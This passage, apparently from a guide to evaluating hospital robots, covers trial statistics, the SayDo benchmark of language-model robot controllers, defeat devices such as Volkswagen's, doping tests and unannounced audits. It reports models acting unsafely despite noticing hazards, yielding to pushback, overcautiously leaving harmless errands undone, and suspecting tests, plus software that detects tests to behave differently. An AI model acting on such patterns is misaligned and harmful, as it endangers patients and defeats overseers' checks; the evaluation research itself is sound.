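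The hospital can use the same method to check a policy against a fixed requirement by replacing r_old with the required rate. The closer the robots' true success rate is to the requirement, the more trials it takes to show that they meet it. If the requirement is 70% and ξ is well chosen, the test needs about 26 trials on average when the robots succeed 90% of the time, and about 770 when they succeed 74% of the time.

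Comparing several policies creates more chances to be wrong. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and the Bonferroni correction used at TRI divides the acceptable error rate equally among them, so each comparison needs much stronger evidence. Once the test has decided a pair, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes that pair's share of the error rate to the undecided pairs, and it also directs new trials towards them. On four of RoboArena's policies, it reached a complete ranking with about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction needed.

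AnyRank can use simulated results to decide which pairs of policies to concentrate on. In one experiment, the simulated scores had almost no correlation with the real scores of the six better policies. AnyRank's guarantee against wrong rankings still held, and it needed about as many physical trials as it did without the simulated results. Good simulated results helped only a little, reducing the number of physical trials on a towel-folding task from 204 to 195.

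Badithela and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry rankings in RoboArena were more definite than the evidence justified. The version that accounts for tasks ranked the policy PG-FSQ first with 2,450 trials, but π0-FAST first with 5,106. Even with the larger number, AnyRank could not separate the top five of the seven policies at 90% confidence. Those five had average progress scores between 40 and 46 out of 100.

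### What a run without failures can show

For serious failures, such as giving a patient somebody else's medicine, the hospital hopes to see none at all in its trials. That doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

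p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a fleet that does 4,000 errands a day, the limits are:

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 380 |
| 300 | 1% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.4 |

After 300 trials without a failure, the hospital still cannot rule out 40 failures a day. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take one robot 2,500 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Even then, a failure every two or three days would still be possible. The scoring would also have to be extremely accurate, because missing even one failure would invalidate the result.

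A fleet with 300 clean trials may well have far fewer than 40 failures a day, since the upper limit is not a prediction, but the trials cannot show that. A good robot can also miss the requirement by chance. One that fails on average once in 1,000 errands has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. If it fails once, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 470 trials in total, with no more than one failure, to get back to 1%.

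The hospital has to choose between these plans before the trials begin. It must not let the developer make a small change after each failure and restart the count until the robot passes. A robot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the developer's changes make no real difference, ten attempts raise the chance of passing at least once to about 40%. If a change does improve the robot, earlier trials do not count towards the new version, but the hospital should still record how many attempts the developer has made.

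### Why repeating one scene counts for less

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same scene are not, because whatever made the robot succeed or fail the first time will probably still be there the next time.

In the shirt-folding results, the policy with the 72% success rate had 25 runs, five from each of five arrangements. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 9 points. But the policy succeeded in all 15 runs from the three easy arrangements and in only 3 of the 10 from the other two. The standard error estimated from the variation among the five arrangements' success rates is at least 17 points. If the five arrangements are a sample of the many in which people leave shirts, the 25 runs provide about as much information as six or seven independent ones.

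If there are n trials in total, m in each scene, and the outcomes of two runs in the same scene have correlation ρ, then

effective number of trials = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

Suppose the hospital runs 300 trials by repeating each of 30 errands ten times. If ρ is 0.5, the trials give as much information as about 55 independent ones. If every repeat of an errand has the same result as the first, they give as much as 30.

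This is a particular problem when nothing fails, because the evaluator normally estimates ρ from how the failures cluster. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate could then be anywhere from 1% (40 failures a day), if the repeats are independent, to 9.5% (380 a day), if they add no information. Running 300 different errands, drawn at random from the records, avoids the problem for about the same amount of robot time, though setting up the scenes takes longer.

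Repeating the same trial makes sense for measuring one particular danger, such as the drip stand in the doorway, but the operator should still move the stand slightly between runs, as staff would.

Trials on the same robot can be related too. At TRI, the cameras and set-up differed noticeably between robot stations, although all used the same model of arm. If one of the hospital's 20 robots has a faulty sensor that makes it fail every errand, 5% of the fleet's work fails. An evaluator who picks three robots at random and runs 100 trials on each has an 85% chance of missing the faulty one. Running 15 trials on each of the 20 robots would find it with the same total of 300 trials.

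## Testing safety through the robot's own control loop

Language models that give the right answer in chat often do the wrong thing when they control a robot. Suppose a nurse tells a ward robot to leave its tray beside bed 4, and the tray holds another patient's tablets. The instruction sounds harmless, but following it could hurt someone. The hospital could describe this scene in a chat window to the model that controls the robot and ask what the robot should do. That test would take little effort and put nobody at risk, but it would leave out the control loop in which the model works. In that loop, the model receives camera images, calls a skill such as "pick" or "place", receives new images, and calls another skill until it ends the errand.

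The most detailed evidence comes from *SayDo*, a benchmark by Benjamin Alt of Convergent Robotics.

### Four ways to test one task

*SayDo* has eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen. In each, the operator gives a benign instruction, but something in the scene makes it dangerous to carry out. For example, the operator asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free space within reach is a child's toy box. The operator never mentions the hazard, but the model can detect it from the scene, a label, a record or what the robot has just done. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person.

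A robot that refused everything would get a perfect score on these tasks. Alt therefore added three other elements, which a hospital could copy.

| Element | Kitchen example | Ward version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous task | A knife, with only a toy box to put it in | Another patient's tablets | Does the robot act unsafely? |
| Benign control | A wooden spoon instead of the knife | The right patient's tablets | Does it refuse harmless work? |
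| Safe alternative | A clear strip of worktop | A locked medicine cabinet beside the bed | Does it find a safe way to do the job? |
| Pushback | The operator insists on the toy box | The nurse says it's fine | Does a refusal last? |

If the model declines, the operator pushes back with up to three scripted replies: reassurance, then a claim of authority, then a complaint about the delay. None adds information about the hazard, so a model that was right to decline has no new reason to comply.

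Each task comes in six settings:

1. The model answers a chat question about an imagined robot.
2. The chat question tells the model that it is the robot.
3. A camera image replaces the written description.
4. The model writes a whole plan in robot commands, working from a text log of what the sensors detect.
5. The model works in a control loop, giving commands and reading an updated text log.
6. The model works in a control loop with camera images, and its commands move a simulated arm.

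Alt ran six models ten times in every combination of task, setting and version. He left out 40 episodes, all from two of the models, in which the hazard never arose because the model had declined an earlier step. That left 11,480 episodes, of which 3,920 were hazardous.

### From chat to a simulated arm

The unsafe-action rate here includes episodes in which the model took an unsafe action only after pushback. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run it.

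| Setting | All six models | Three open-weight models | Three closed-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, imagined robot | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Chat, as the robot | 13% | 18% | 7% |
| Image | 24% | 35% | 13% |
| Plan | 32% | 49% | 15% |
| Control loop, text | 38% | 60% | 16% |
| Control loop, simulator | 47% | 83% | 8% |

The rate of unsafe behaviour rose from chat to the simulator only in the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. In chat, DeepSeek was as safe as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a hospital relying on chat results could have judged the three equally safe. In the simulator, the two GPT models acted unsafely in 1 of 200 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2's rate varied between 11% and 31% across the settings, with no clear trend.

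Ten runs of the same task are not independent because they share a scene, so Alt estimates the uncertainty from the eleven tasks. The rate rose by 33 percentage points overall, with a 95% interval from 22 to 43, and it rose in all eleven tasks. If the setting made no difference, each task's rate would be equally likely to rise or fall, and the chance of all eleven moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 1 in 1,000.

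The scoring methods differed, which can create a false gap. A language model judged the answers in the first four settings, while a program scored the control loops from the state of the simulated world or the text log. Alt checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 48, including all 33 "safe" verdicts on tasks with a hazard. By the formula for runs without failures, up to about 9% of such verdicts could still be wrong. That is too few to explain a 33-point rise.

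It is less clear which part of controlling a robot causes the trouble. Telling the model that it was the robot had no measurable effect. Between neighbouring settings, only the change from a description to an image made a difference that eleven tasks could reliably detect. Some hazards are also easier to notice in one setting than in another. In one task, a curtain hangs just above a candle. DeepSeek refused to light the candle in all ten text-loop episodes and lit it in all ten simulator episodes. The model could read the distance to the curtain in the text log, but in the simulator it had to judge the distance from images. A ward robot would also have to judge distance from images, so a test that supplies it in words is easier than the real task.

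### Noticing the hazard and acting anyway

In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard before acting. In one episode, DeepSeek wrote that mixing two liquids would release a toxic gas, then poured one into the other and mentioned the gas in its final report. Better cameras alone would not have prevented this, because the model had already identified the hazard.

The share was 90% in the four settings without a control loop and 55% in the two with one. In those two, the model showed no sign of noticing the hazard in about a third of unsafe episodes. Part of this difference may come from the measurement, which relies on visible output and reasoning. The open-weight models return their full reasoning, Claude Fable 5.2 returns summaries, and the GPT models return very little.

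Models also gave way to pushback more often in a control loop than in chat. Among episodes in which the model first declined, 10% of those in chat and 22% of those in the loops ended in the hazardous action. About three-quarters of these reversals came after the first reply to the refusal, which was only a reassurance.

Without pushback, *SayDo* would have measured a much lower unsafe-action rate for Claude Fable 5.2. In the control loops, Claude acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes (1%), but it gave way to pushback in 54 more, which raised its rate to 25%. The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback. To predict Claude's rate on a ward, the hospital would need to know how often staff insist after a refusal. If they insisted after half of the refusals, and Claude responded as it did to the scripted pushback, its rate would be about 13%.

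### Finding a safe way, and refusing too much

When the scene offered a safe way to do the job, models took it in 55% of episodes without a control loop and 29% of episodes with one. Having that option lowered the unsafe-action rate in the loops from 40% to 25%. Alt suggests that some unsafe actions therefore come from a drive to complete the task rather than indifference to the hazard. The GPT models declined or asked a question in 84% of the loop episodes that offered a safe way to do the job.

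They were also overcautious on the benign controls. In the loops, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of these harmless tasks undone and GPT-6 Astra 28%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models. Failed skill calls preceded only 11% of GPT-6.1 Sol's undone tasks and 26% of Astra's. Most of the undone tasks were in the laboratory, where the robot often stopped to ask where it should pour a harmless liquid, a question a laboratory manager might welcome.

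Suppose 40 of the hospital's daily errands contain a hazard and 400 others look similar but are harmless. If staff always insisted, robots with the same rates as Claude Fable 5.2 had in the loops would act unsafely about 10 times a day and leave about 50 harmless errands undone. With GPT-6 Astra's rates, they would act unsafely fewer than 2 times a day and leave about 110 harmless errands undone. The hospital may well prefer the second result, but it would need people to do the errands the robots left undone.

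### Whether suspicion of a test made models safer

In early versions of the benchmark, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard right away. Alt therefore put one or two innocuous tasks before each hazardous one, as in an ordinary shift. For example, the robot puts a rubber duck in the toy box before the operator mentions a knife.

The control loop did not entirely remove the models' suspicion that they were being tested. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, they voiced suspicion in 19% of those without a control loop and 6% of those with one. DeepSeek, which accounted for most of these episodes, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39% of the others. Kimi K3 also acted unsafely less often when it voiced suspicion (25% against 38%), as did Qwen3.8-27B, though the difference was smaller (57% against 63%).

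These figures would reflect a recognition gap if suspicion made the models safer, but the comparison cannot show that it did, because the suspicious episodes differed from the others in other ways too. DeepSeek voiced 84% of its suspicions outside the control loops, where it acted unsafely less often anyway. Assigning every episode the average unsafe-action rate for its setting gives an average of 28% for the suspicious episodes and 37% for the others, so the mix of settings alone would produce nearly two-thirds of the observed difference.

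The hazard itself may explain some of the rest. In the simulator, DeepSeek voiced suspicion in 29% of hazardous episodes and 14% of benign controls, so hazards seem to prompt suspicion. An obvious hazard could make a model more likely to suspect a test and more likely to decline, even if the suspicion didn't affect the decision. Suspicion can also lead a model to comply. In one episode, DeepSeek guessed that the test required it to pour the chemicals, and it poured them. To isolate the effect of suspicion, an evaluator would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same.

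Explicit suspicion of a test also cannot explain why DeepSeek was so much safer in chat. When it answered questions about an imagined robot, its reasoning contained no such suspicion in 43 of 110 episodes, and at most 2 of those 43 were unsafe. In the simulator, its reasoning contained none in 78 episodes, and at least 56 of those were unsafe. Suspicion that never appeared in the reasoning could still have contributed, but most of the difference looks like a coverage gap, because answering a question and controlling a robot are different conditions even when neither looks like a test.

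### Chat and control on physical robots

*SayDo* ran only in simulation. Its software also completed some placements that the simulated arm had failed to complete, so its results are better evidence of the models' decisions than of physical accidents. Two smaller studies used physical arms, and *SayDo* adapted two of its tasks from them.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five harmful instructions, most of which sound mundane, such as putting a can on a burner when the can holds compressed air. The models refused 73% of the requests in text. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18% to 25%, depending on the form of the control commands. Six of the models then controlled a physical robot by choosing positions for its grippers, and they refused 18% of 612 trials, compared with 19% in simulation. Three also controlled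 it by setting joint angles, and the gap was larger, with refusals in 41% of physical trials and 31% of simulated ones.

Part of the problem was that the models often misidentified objects in the images. But when Sun and colleagues supplied a list of the objects, refusals in the control loop did not increase. Only 12 of 214 refusals on the physical robot came partway through a task, so an evaluator should include hazards that become visible only after the robot has begun.

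Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, more directly compared how GPT-6 Astra behaved when controlling a low-cost arm with how it answered when asked about the same instructions. The three tasks included putting a knife in a toy basket. When controlling the arm, the model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in 4, failing in the others because it handled the objects badly. Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images from each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of 15 harmless ones.

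Fifteen trials are too few to give a precise rate, and asking a model whether it would carry out an instruction suggests that safety is at issue. Still, a chat test would have given this model a perfect score. Counting only completed harm would also have been misleading, because a more capable arm might have completed more of the attempts. A hospital should therefore count dangerous attempts as well as accidents.

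Grover's result is hard to reconcile with the low rates for GPT-6 Astra in *SayDo*, but differences in set-up may explain the discrepancy. Grover's model controlled the joints directly, was instructed to work towards the user's goal, and could give up only on goals it could not achieve. The models in *SayDo* called ready-made skills, could speak to the operator, and had safety rules in their instructions. No experiment has varied these features separately.

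The three studies are not fully independent, because they all used the same test software, which Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inspect Robots*. The software includes guards that can limit or block a movement, for instance to protect the hardware, but the standard guards do not judge whether an instruction is safe to follow. Alt ran DeepSeek on an earlier version of his benchmark with both this software and his own, and the results were similar, so the shared software probably does not explain DeepSeek's high rates.

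Developers are also starting to test how models act. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures, among other things, whether a controller refuses unsafe skill calls and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

### What carries over to RL-trained policies

*SayDo* tested general-purpose models that had not been trained by RL as robot policies, and conventional motion planners moved the simulated arm. The results therefore concern the part of a robot that decides what to do and are not evidence about RL-trained policies that walk, steer or grasp. Many such policies take no verbal instructions, so they cannot explain a refusal or respond to pushback, and they produce no written reasoning that evaluators could check for suspicion of a test.

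Pairing a hazardous task with a harmless one still works for these policies. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that require nearly the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. Chen, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the VLAs got better at those, they also carried out the hazardous versions more often, so their apparent safety early in training was partly due to a lack of skill. The experiment used imitation, so it does not show what RL would do, but a reward for task completion alone would not discourage the hazardous versions either.

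If a ward robot's controller chooses among RL-trained skills, the hospital needs to test the controller's decisions through the software it will use in deployment. The hospital also needs to test each skill around hazards such as a drip stand in a doorway, because the controller can correctly decide to deliver a tray and the robot can still knock over the stand while following its driving policy.

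## Testing without notice

In an unannounced test, the evaluator withholds the time and form of the test from the robot and, where possible, from the staff who work with it and the company that developed it. The trials described so far could all take place on a date that the whole hospital knows. Suppose the hospital announces that it will test its robots next Tuesday in the east corridor, along a taped route. The staff, the developer and the robot could each change the result in a different way.

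### What each party could change

The ward staff could move parked beds, wipe the robots' lenses, charge the batteries and stay nearby to free a robot that gets stuck. They need not intend to cheat, since people often tidy up before a visit. The developer could install software it has tuned for the east corridor, or have an engineer watch remotely. The robot could respond to the tape. These changes affect different terms in the formula from the first section.

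| Who has notice | What could change | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ward staff | Crowding, obstacles, cleaning, help on hand | p(x), the mix of conditions |
| Developer | Software version, tuning, remote support | m, the robot's performance in given conditions |
| Robot | Its own behaviour | m(x,1) in place of m(x,0) |

Keeping the test date secret mainly prevents people from preparing for the test. A policy that responds to tape used in the test will do so whether or not the test was announced. To prevent the robot from responding to such cues, the evaluator has to change the form of the test.

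A hospital can also measure the effect of notice by choosing at random which tests to announce. Suppose the robots succeed on 91 of 100 announced errands and 84 of 100 unannounced ones. The difference is 7 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 9 points, so chance could explain it. At the same success rates, the hospital would need about 170 errands of each kind for the 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. It could then announce tests to only the staff, or only the developer, to find out whose preparation accounts for the difference.

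### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented case of a physical machine that behaved differently under test. To get a new model approved, a carmaker had to show that it met emission limits on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The driver followed a published speed profile. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. The agency's case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016.

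US law calls such software a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) splits it into a detector, a change of behaviour and the resulting gap between test and road. The detector typically looks for steering and timing patterns characteristic of a dynamometer, where the car follows a fixed profile without turning. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) recounts how a team led by the computer scientist Kirill Levchenko found Volkswagen's detector by reading the code. They got copies from the company's maintenance website and from car enthusiasts' forums. The check was labelled the "acoustic condition" in the code.

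Engineers designed this behaviour and the cars did not learn it, so the case is no evidence of how often RL produces the same result. It does show that a machine can pass official tests for years while behaving differently in ordinary use. Surprise alone would not have exposed the difference if the test itself stayed the same. If an inspector had taken a customer's car without warning and run it through the standard cycle, the software would have recognised the cycle and the car would have passed.

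### What the road tests found

The discovery came from measuring diesel emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group, hired West Virginia University to do the road tests. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over set routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three cars were also tested in a laboratory. The cars were rented, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen's emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, so the manufacturer had no chance to prepare them. The report cost about $50,000.

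*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. These figures measure the total gap between the permitted level and emissions on the road, and don't separate the effects of coverage and recognition. A real road has hills, traffic and hard acceleration that the laboratory cycle lacks, so even an engine without test-detecting code may emit more there. The factor of 35 was a strong reason for suspicion, but the code was needed to show that the cars were detecting tests.

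A week after it formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance programmes. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), who develop methods for finding hidden behaviour in software, blame the scandal on reliance on a single, precisely defined test that was trivial for engineers to recognise. Europe has since replaced the old test cycle with a single, more realistic one and added Real Driving Emissions tests on public roads.

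The road tests have looser limits than the laboratory test. The laboratory limit for NOx is 80 mg/km, while the road limit was 168 mg/km for cars approved in 2020 or earlier and is 120 mg/km for later ones. A regulator that moves a test into the real world must decide how much worse a result to accept there, and a hospital would face the same decision. A later ICCT analysis of European diesels built before road testing began in 2017 found NOx levels that were "suspicious" by its own thresholds in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages.

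### Robust cleanness

Road tests change many conditions at once. A more selective approach is to change the test only slightly and see whether the behaviour changes sharply. Some computer scientists use the term "software doping" for hidden functions that work against the user or society, and call software without them "clean". *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) shows why "clean" is hard to define well.

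Their example is a toy emission controller. It reads the position x of the throttle and injects a dose of fluid that reduces NOx, and the emissions are

NOx = x³ / (2 · dose)

The honest program always injects a dose of x², where x is the throttle value. The doped program injects x² within the laboratory range of 0 to 1, but only x above it. The two programs therefore behave identically in any check restricted to that range. When the throttle moves from 1 to 2, emissions rise from 0.5 to 1 in the honest program and from 0.5 to 2 in the doped one.

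The better definition, robust cleanness, therefore also covers inputs near those of the official test. It has three main ingredients:

- the standard inputs, which are the conditions of the official test;
- an input tolerance, κᵢ, which is how far conditions may move from the standard and still count;
- an output tolerance, κₒ, which is how far the result may then move.

If a program P gives one definite output for each input, it is robustly clean when, for every standard input i and every other input i′,

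if distance(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then distance(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κₒ

In the toy example, κₒ is 1. The honest program's output changes by 0.5 between throttle positions 1 and 2, which is acceptable, and the doped program's changes by 1.5, which is too much.

Many systems can give different outputs for the same input. For these, the definition requires every possible output under i to have a counterpart within κₒ under i′, and vice versa. When the input is a sequence, such as a drive, the requirement applies only until the sequence first differs from the standard one by more than κᵢ.

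This definition does not refer to intention, which Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues leave out in *Facets of Software Doping* (2016) because it is so hard to establish. They mention an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs, which looked deliberate but turned out to be caused by a software fault. Leaving out intention makes the definition suitable for learned policies, because the evaluator can find a harmful change in behaviour without first deciding whether the policy "knows" about tests.

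### A doping test on a real car

*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2019) turned robust cleanness into a test that needs no access to the code. At each step, the test program either chooses the next input within the tolerance or reads an output from the machine. The machine fails if an output is further from the standard result than κₒ allows, and passes that test if it reaches the planned length without such an output.

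A person has to drive the car, and people cannot follow a speed profile exactly. The program therefore generates a profile, the driver follows it as well as possible, and the program evaluates the speeds the driver actually reached.

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns tested a Nissan NV200 Evalia on a dynamometer. They set the input tolerance at 15 km/h and the output tolerance at 180 mg/km of NOx. They drove the standard European cycle, which lasts 1,180 seconds, and then two variations on it.

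| Drive | NOx (mg/km) | CO₂ (g/km) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cycle | 180 | 189 | Reference |
| Harder acceleration in four places | 204 | 186 | Pass |
| Speed rising and falling by up to 5 km/h throughout | 584 | 182 | Fail |

The last drive stayed within 14 km/h of the standard one but produced more than three times as much NOx. Higher fuel use doesn't explain the increase, since the car emitted slightly less CO₂.

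The result shows that the car broke the researchers' contract, but not that it had a defeat device. Their input distance depends only on speed. In the failed drive the speed was almost always changing, and Biewer, Baum and colleagues later treated acceleration as one of the two main influences on NOx. Part of the increase could therefore come from unsteady driving rather than a defeat device. The reference is also doubtful because the results of the standard drive did not match the car's data sheet. The researchers attributed this to a lack of calibration and of the fine-tuning a manufacturer would do before an official test.

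A system that fails such a test is not clean, provided the reference includes all of its normal behaviour. Passing does not prove that it is clean, because each test shows only one run and the definition covers every run the system could produce.

The 2019 method also did not specify which variations to try, so Biewer, Baum and colleagues added a search. They recorded ordinary drives in two Audi A6 diesels and used the recordings to build a model that predicts NOx for any combination of speed and acceleration. A program then tried up to 3,000 variations of the standard cycle, looking for one that would break the contract. Testers would then drive the worst variation in the real car and, if the prediction was wrong, correct the model and search again. The researchers left that step for future work, so their results for the Audis are predictions.

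### The same test for a ward robot

For the hospital, the standard input could be the errand the robots completed to gain approval, with a taped route, normal lighting and a person standing at a marked spot. The output could be clearance, the smallest distance between the robot and a person during the errand. The requirement might then be that clearance falls by no more than 15 cm if the route shifts by up to 30 cm, the lighting changes by up to 20%, or the floor markings change in any way.

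The phrase "in any way" sets the distance for floor markings to zero, because they should make no difference. The diesel contract likewise set the distance to zero for everything except speed. Removing the tape leaves the task unchanged, so any resulting drop in clearance is part of the recognition gap. If clearance drops when the lights are dimmer, the robot is sensitive to light, which is a coverage problem. The hospital should therefore change the tape and the lights in separate trials before combining them.

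Clearance varies from one errand to the next, so one run of each kind is not enough. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the hospital runs 20 errands with each set-up. The margin of error on the difference between two averages is then

1.96 × 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6 cm

If clearance averages 90 cm with the tape and 62 cm without it, the drop is 28 cm, give or take 6, and the robot fails. If it averages 84 cm in dimmer light, the drop is 6 cm, give or take 6, and the robot passes. A drop of 11 cm would be inconclusive, because the true drop could be anything from 5 to 17 cm. Running about 80 errands with each set-up would halve the margin of error and settle the result.

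Averages can hide occasional bad behaviour, as with the digital organisms that performed certain tasks only half the time. If the robot passes within 20 cm of somebody on one untaped errand in ten, the average distance hardly changes. Under the rule that every output needs a counterpart, the hospital should also compare the closest passes. If the robot never came within 70 cm of anyone on the taped route, a pass at 20 cm on an untaped errand is a warning even when the averages agree. But 20 taped errands may have missed such a pass, so the hospital should run more of them before calling it a violation.

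A visitor may step out of a doorway a second later on one errand than on another, and a strict moment-by-moment comparison would treat these as very different scenes. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) extends doping tests to allow for such shifts in timing.

### When the tolerances are wrong

The same car can pass or fail depending on the output tolerance, which is how far its emissions may differ from those on the standard cycle. Biewer, Baum and colleagues predicted that the older of their two Audis would emit about 85 mg/km of NOx on the standard cycle, and they set its tolerance at 88 mg/km. The search found a variation with a prediction of 182 mg/km, an increase of about 97 mg/km, so the car narrowly failed. It would have passed easily with the 180 mg/km tolerance used for the Nissan. The newer Audi's prediction was 9 mg/km on the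 standard cycle and never exceeded 11 mg/km in 100 searches, so it would have passed with almost any tolerance.

If the output tolerance is too loose, real changes pass the test, and if it is too tight, a robot fails because of ordinary variation. The input tolerance can also be too narrow or too wide. D'Argenio and colleagues note that Volkswagen's software worked properly only in, or very close to, laboratory conditions. Tests that stayed too close to those conditions would never have exposed it. Similarly, a hospital that moves the tape by only a few centimetres has not removed the cue. If the input tolerance is too wide, it includes conditions in which the robot ought to behave differently. For example, a robot in a much narrower corridor cannot keep 90 cm from everyone and should slow down or wait.

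A sharp boundary creates a problem of its own, because a system can meet the contract up to the boundary and change abruptly just beyond it. D'Argenio and colleagues offer a more flexible version in which the permitted change in output depends on the change in input:

distance(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f( distance(i, i′) )

The hospital might allow clearance to fall by 5 cm plus a third of any shift in the route. Clearance could then fall by 15 cm if the route shifted by 30 cm, and by 25 cm if it shifted by 60 cm.

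Robust cleanness is also relative to the system's own behaviour in the standard test. A robot that always passes within 20 cm of people is consistent and therefore clean, so the hospital needs a fixed minimum clearance as well. The definition counts changes in both directions, so a robot that gave people much more room without the tape would fail. For safety, the hospital can count only decreases in clearance.

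Someone has to set the tolerances before the test. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns would like manufacturers to state them publicly so that customers can compare products, but they also suggest the authorities could set them. If a manufacturer refuses to state any, a tester can choose very generous tolerances, since exceeding even those would be convincing evidence.

### Timing, set-ups, robots and software versions

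Malicious programs often check whether they are running in an analyst's test environment and behave harmlessly if they are. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who test AI agents should allow for agents doing the same. It recommends running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment, reporting the worst result, and repeating audits at unpredictable times after deployment. It is a position paper about software agents and contains no measurements, but its advice transfers easily to robots.

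Random timing is harder to get right than it looks. If the hospital picks one random day each month, staff can relax as soon as that month's test is over. If no test has happened by the 29th, they can be almost certain that one is coming. It is better to draw lots every day, with a 1 in 30 chance of a test. This still gives about one test a month, but past tests reveal nothing about the next. If the developer runs an unapproved software version for 30 days, the chance that at least one test falls in that period is

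1 − (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 64%

Random timing would occasionally leave long stretches without a test, and about 5% of 90-day periods would contain none. The hour, ward and errand should also be drawn at random, in proportion to the robots' real work, which narrows the coverage gap as well.

Reporting the worst set-up keeps good results from hiding a bad one. Suppose clearance averages 90, 88, 91 and 62 cm in four set-ups, the last one without tape. The overall average is about 83 cm, only 7 cm below the standard result, although one set-up clearly fails. The worst result tends to look worse than it should, because a set-up can come last partly through bad luck. If ten set-ups were equally good, with 20 errands in each and the same variation as before, the lowest average would typically be about 3 cm too low. The hospital can correct for this by running the worst set-up again and reporting the new figure.

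The hospital should choose the robots for each test at random from those on duty, without cleaning or recalibrating them first. A robot that the developer delivers for the test may have had special attention. Renting the diesels avoided this problem.

To check that the robot runs the same software in tests and in daily work, the hospital can record a cryptographic hash at approval. This is a short code calculated from the software files, and changing any file changes the code. It has to cover the policy, the settings and the language-model controller's instructions. The hospital then checks that the code still matches at each test and at random times in between. If the controller runs on the developer's servers, the hospital cannot calculate the hash itself and has to rely on the developer's word or an outside auditor. Hash checks would not have stopped Volkswagen's cheating, because its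 cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. The hospital therefore also has to vary the test set-ups.

Some people have to know about a test in advance. On a ward with patients, somebody must be able to stop the robot, and the nurse in charge may need to know that an apparent emergency is staged. The evaluator can tell only one or two people, who neither prepare the robots nor score the trials, and leave a sealed record of the date and plan with them. The developer may also spot a test afterwards in the robots' data, especially if the errand was unusual, and tune the next version to it, so the next test needs a different set-up. The least conspicuous option is to mix test errands into the robots' ordinary work. An outside inspector can demand these arrangements only if the contract or the law allows it.

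## Placing probes in normal operation

An evaluator can use the fleet's 4,000 daily errands for testing without taking a robot off the ward. One way is to give a new policy data from ordinary errands and see what it would do. Another is to add embedded probes, which are test tasks or objects placed among the robots' ordinary work. The table lists four methods, from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What happens | What it can measure | What it misses |
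|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A new policy receives live data while the old one moves the robot | Where the two would act differently | Where the new policy's actions would lead |
| Replay | A new policy works from recordings | Its choices in past situations | Situations that only the new policy would get into |
| Test errands | A test request joins the ordinary queue | Everything the robot does on that request | Hazards that nobody has turned into an errand |
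| Stand-ins | A harmless object imitates a hazard | How the robot sees, moves and stops near it | Hazards that nobody can imitate safely |

### Shadow mode

Suppose the developer offers the hospital a new policy. In shadow mode, the new policy receives the live camera images and requests while the old policy stays in control. The new policy only logs what it would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, recommends this step after simulator tests and before a limited release in which the new policy does a small share of the real work.

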